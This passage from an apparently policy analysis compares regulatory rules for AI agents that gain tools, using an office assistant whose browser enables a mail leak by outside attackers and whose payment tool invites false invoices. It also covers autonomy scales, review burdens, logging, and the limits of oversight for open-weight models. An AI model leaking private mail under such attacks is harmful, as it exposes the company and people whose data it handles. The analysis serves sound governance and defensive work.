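The checks also create problems for the deployer. If the policy engine fails, the deployer must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues say that agents should stop wherever regulation requires the checks. The engine's logs may contain the same private data that its policies protect, so the deployer has to restrict access to the logs too. And when a supplier's agent deals with a customer's agent, each company's engine covers only its own side, so it is possible that neither has the full path.

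## One agent judged under each rule

As the office assistant gains its five tools, two of the additions create clear dangers. Browsing makes the mail leak possible, and payments expose the company to false invoices. Ideally, a rule would make somebody examine the assistant just before it gains each of these two tools. Sending email and running code are dangerous too, but how dangerous depends on who receives the email and which machine runs the code, so the comparison uses only the leak and the invoice.

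### Six rules and five tools

The results depend on how a regulator fills in each rule. These versions seem reasonable:

- The list of dangerous tools names code execution and payments, because either can do serious damage alone.
- For the rating by attainable tools, testers examine the assistant once, before it gets its first tool, with all five connected.
- For the class of the riskiest tool, reading email and browsing count as low risk, sending and code as medium, and payments as high. Each rise in the assistant's class leads to a review.
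- The catch-all applies if the deployer knows of a harmful use. This deployer is honest and knows of none.
- The change-of-use rule compares each new tool with an approved use, "correspondence and scheduling". Only payments fall outside it.
- The ban on combinations is Meta's Rule of Two. Whenever a new tool would give the assistant all three of the rule's properties, the deployer has to restrict that tool.

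| Rule | Read email | Browse | Send email | Run code | Pay | Mail leak | False invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of dangerous tools | – | – | – | Review | Review | Too late | On time |
| Attainable tools | Review | – | – | – | – | Too early | Too early |
| Class of riskiest tool | – | – | Review | – | Review | Too late | On time |
| Catch-all on known use | – | – | – | – | – | Never | Never |
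| Change of use | – | – | – | – | Review | Too late | On time |
| Banned combination | – | Review | Review | Review | Review | On time | On time |

Three of the rules lead to a review only after the leak is possible. If the deployer stopped adding tools after the browser, that review would never happen. If it did happen, it might still miss the leak, because someone checking a payment tool has little reason to ask about the browser.

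The ban is the only rule that gives the right result for both dangers, but the test favours it because Meta wrote it to address attacks by strangers, and both dangers are of that kind.

Testing the agent with all the tools comes too early for both dangers. This is safer than testing too late, but it burdens customers who want only a mail reader.

The result under the change-of-use rule depends on how the approved use is worded. If it ruled out sending anything outside the company, adding the browser would lead to a review in time. EU law has a similar test for high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists new links to outside software among the changes that may qualify.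 Adding a browser to a high-risk agent might therefore trigger a new assessment, but the office assistant is not high-risk.

The riskiest-tool rule works better if it scores the whole agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of their data and the routes by which data can leave. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk class, whatever its other scores. The mail reader would probably score 2 for confidential data. Adding a browser would open an outside route for that data, which scores 3, so the assistant would become high-risk when it gained a way to leak the data. But a weather assistant that searches the web would get the same 3 with no private data to leak. Adding payments also could not raise the office assistant's class any further, though Liu and colleagues tell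 users to reassess an agent whenever its tools change.

### Reviews for 1,000 assistants

Suppose 1,000 deployers each build one such assistant and add the five tools one at a time, in the same order, making 5,000 additions in total. Each assistant gets its own reviews, and nobody changes a tool after adding it.

The last row of the table comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which proposes that an outside body certify how independently an agent may act. Adding a tool can invalidate the certificate, so the developer would have to renew it, though minor updates could go through faster.

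| Rule | Reviews per assistant | Reviews for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| List of dangerous tools | 2 | 2,000 |
| Attainable tools | 1 | 1,000 |
| Class of riskiest tool | 2 | 2,000 |
| Catch-all on known use | 0 | 0 |
| Change of use | 1 | 1,000 |
| Banned combination | 4 | 4,000 |
| Certificate for every tool | 5 | 5,000 |

The zero for the catch-all is a little misleading, because deployers would still have to watch for warning signs. If those signs wrongly flagged 2% of the additions, staff would have to investigate 100 false alarms.

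The US Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025. If each assistant needed five certificates, 6,100 assistants would take up that entire capacity. Britain made 10,921 decisions on standard individual export licences in the same year, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. That many decisions would cover fewer than 2,200 assistants.

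Delays would also add up. The average US application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, partly because the Commerce Department lost about 20% of its staff, according to a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). At 62 days per certificate, an assistant that gained its tools one after another would wait 310 days for all five.

These reviews would differ in effort, however. Software could check the Rule of Two almost instantly if the tools were labelled, while experts might need weeks to test an agent thoroughly with all its tools. Deployers could also share results. If all 1,000 assistants had the same model, tools and permissions, they would pass through only five configurations, and five reviews could replace 5,000. Real deployers would make different choices, but a regulator could still approve common configurations once for all deployers.

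Some reviews don't need a person. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a system for agents used in bank lending, in which every change must pass an automatic gate before it goes live. The gate records what it accepts and rejects in a log that is hard to alter unnoticed, so an examiner can check the decisions later.

More human review is not always safer. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a company could send all of an agent's actions to a human reviewer and satisfy the letter of the AI Act's oversight rule while defeating its purpose. Feng and colleagues worry that users who approve action after action will stop reading what they approve.

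Many tools also change over time, and the count does not include those changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of a sample of MCP servers and found that their makers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. If the 5,000 tools followed this pattern, 1,625 of them would be modified and need a second review.

### Levels of autonomy

The main alternative to classifying agents by their tools or purpose is to classify them by how much they do without a person. The idea draws heavily on self-driving cars. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company behind a self-driving system, rather than the person in the seat, is responsible for how the car drives itself.

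Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) applies this to AI agents. It proposes five levels based on three criteria: how general the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. The main aim is to settle who pays for harm. Users would be liable for most of what a simple, closely supervised agent does, and developers would take on more of the liability as users lose control. Users would keep some responsibility even at level 5, because they might otherwise carelessly choose the most independent agent, believing someone else would pay.

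Rules based on autonomy levels can catch a change that rules based on new tools miss, such as a user switching on automatic approval for emails. An Anthropic study suggests this is common. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the company's coding agent tended to move towards automatic approval. They also interrupted the agent more often when something looked wrong, so they were still paying some attention.

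But an agent can gain tools without changing level. Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs each step to an observer who can only watch the agent and switch it off. An agent that runs unattended with only a calculator is highly autonomous but nearly harmless.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) therefore adds a second scale, called agency. At level 1, the model has no tools. Level 2 adds safe local tools, level 3 read-only access to outside sources, level 4 changes that are easy to undo, and level 5 actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. The table applies both scales to an assistant that starts at autonomy level 4, where it asks before doing anything consequential.

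| Change to the assistant | Autonomy | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| The mail reader gains a browser | Stays at 4 | Stays at 3 |
| It sends emails, with approval, instead of only saving drafts | Stays at 4 | Rises from 4 to 5 |
| It gains payments, with approval for each | Stays at 4 | Stays at 5 |
| The user switches on automatic approval | Rises from 4 to 5 | Stays at 5 |

The leak becomes possible in the first row, where neither number changes. Browsing counts as reading on both scales, and an assistant at autonomy level 4 would probably not ask permission to open a web page. Safin and Balta consider a highly autonomous agent with read-only access acceptable even under strict compliance rules, because it cannot alter any records. Their example is an agent that monitors new legislation, which is public. An agent that reads private mail and browses the web has the same position as that agent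 on both scales, but it can leak the mail.

Interface might do better here because full web access counts towards its levels. But it does not explain how much a browser should count if the user's control stays the same, and it acknowledges that putting the levels into practice is a key challenge.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier scales, including Interface's, often confuse what an agent can do with what it may do. Its framework, written for ExxonMobil, rates the two separately. At the third of its five permission levels, an agent's actions need a person's approval, a way to undo them or some other protection. A payment would clearly need approval. A web request looks harmless but could leak mail, which nobody can take back. A reviewer who thought of the leak would restrict the request too, but as with the other scales, another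 reviewer might not think of it.

### What a regulator can see and stop

Regulators of agents have an advantage over export control officials, who have trouble following goods after they leave the exporter. This is the most important limit of the comparison with export control. The US State Department checks what happens to some arms exports, and just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. The share among all shipments is probably lower if officials concentrate on suspicious ones.

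A hosted agent, by contrast, stays connected to its provider, which can record its requests and cut it off. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide within hours of the June letter, while the maker of the pressure gauges in Iran could not switch them off.

This advantage mostly disappears with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can still log its own agent and show the records to a regulator, but a dishonest company can turn the logging off, and the model's developer may never know that the agent exists. Companies that host tools can still help, since a bank can refuse a payment whichever model the agent uses, but nobody outside the company deploying the agent can block code that runs on that company's own computer.

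Outsiders may also struggle to identify the tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026) checked 464 MCP servers reachable from the internet and found that 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Many may have been temporary by design, but an investigator who found a server's address in a log might have nothing left to examine.

### Single shipments and constant changes

An official can license an export once because it happens on a particular day, but an agent's permissions can change at any time, so any approval becomes less reliable as it ages. Bharti measured about two description changes a day for every 1,000 entries in the official MCP registry. If each of the 5,000 tools came from a different server, reviewers would see about ten changes a day.

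Most individual servers change much less than this suggests. Three-quarters of those that Bharti followed never changed in 89 days, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Reviewers could also start with servers that change silently, which Kraishan found had nearly three times the odds of a serious security warning from a scanner. Hand checks confirmed only about 56% of a sample of the scanner's warnings, so a silent change doesn't prove that a server has a problem.

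An agent's behaviour can also drift while its tools and permissions stay the same, for example because of what it has stored in memory. *AI Agents Under EU Law* calls this the hardest case for the substantial-modification test, because current monitoring is not designed to detect it. A pressure gauge works the same way after it is sold, so export officials do not have this problem with it.

But permissions are easier to take back than goods. A regulator or a security team could let the assistant send email for a month, read the logs and then withdraw the permission. They could therefore reasonably approve some tools on weaker evidence than an export licence requires, as long as a mistake in the first month would do little harm.

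### Agencies and penalties

Export control has a licensing agency and serious penalties, including the nine-year prison sentence in the Iran gauge case, while many rules for agents have neither. US banking regulators replaced their guidance on financial models in April 2026, and the new version leaves out generative and agentic AI, as *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* reports. The regulators plan to ask for information on the subject first. Liu and colleagues describe most of the general frameworks they reviewed as largely voluntary.

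The EU will have binding duties for high-risk systems from December 2027, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that its authorities rely largely on reports made before a system goes on the market. Even if those reports are accurate at the time, they may contain little information about what agents do later.

Developers have not volunteered much information either. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a database of 67 agents. Fewer than 20% of their developers had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reported outside safety tests. Those figures are from April 2025, and practice may have improved since.

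Ordinary negligence law fills part of the gap. Courts look at industry standards and best practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, as Interface notes. If enough companies adopted something like the Rule of Two, a deployer that ignored it could have trouble defending itself, even though no agency enforces the rule. But the injured person would have to prove who caused the harm, and a lawsuit would normally come only after the mail had leaked.
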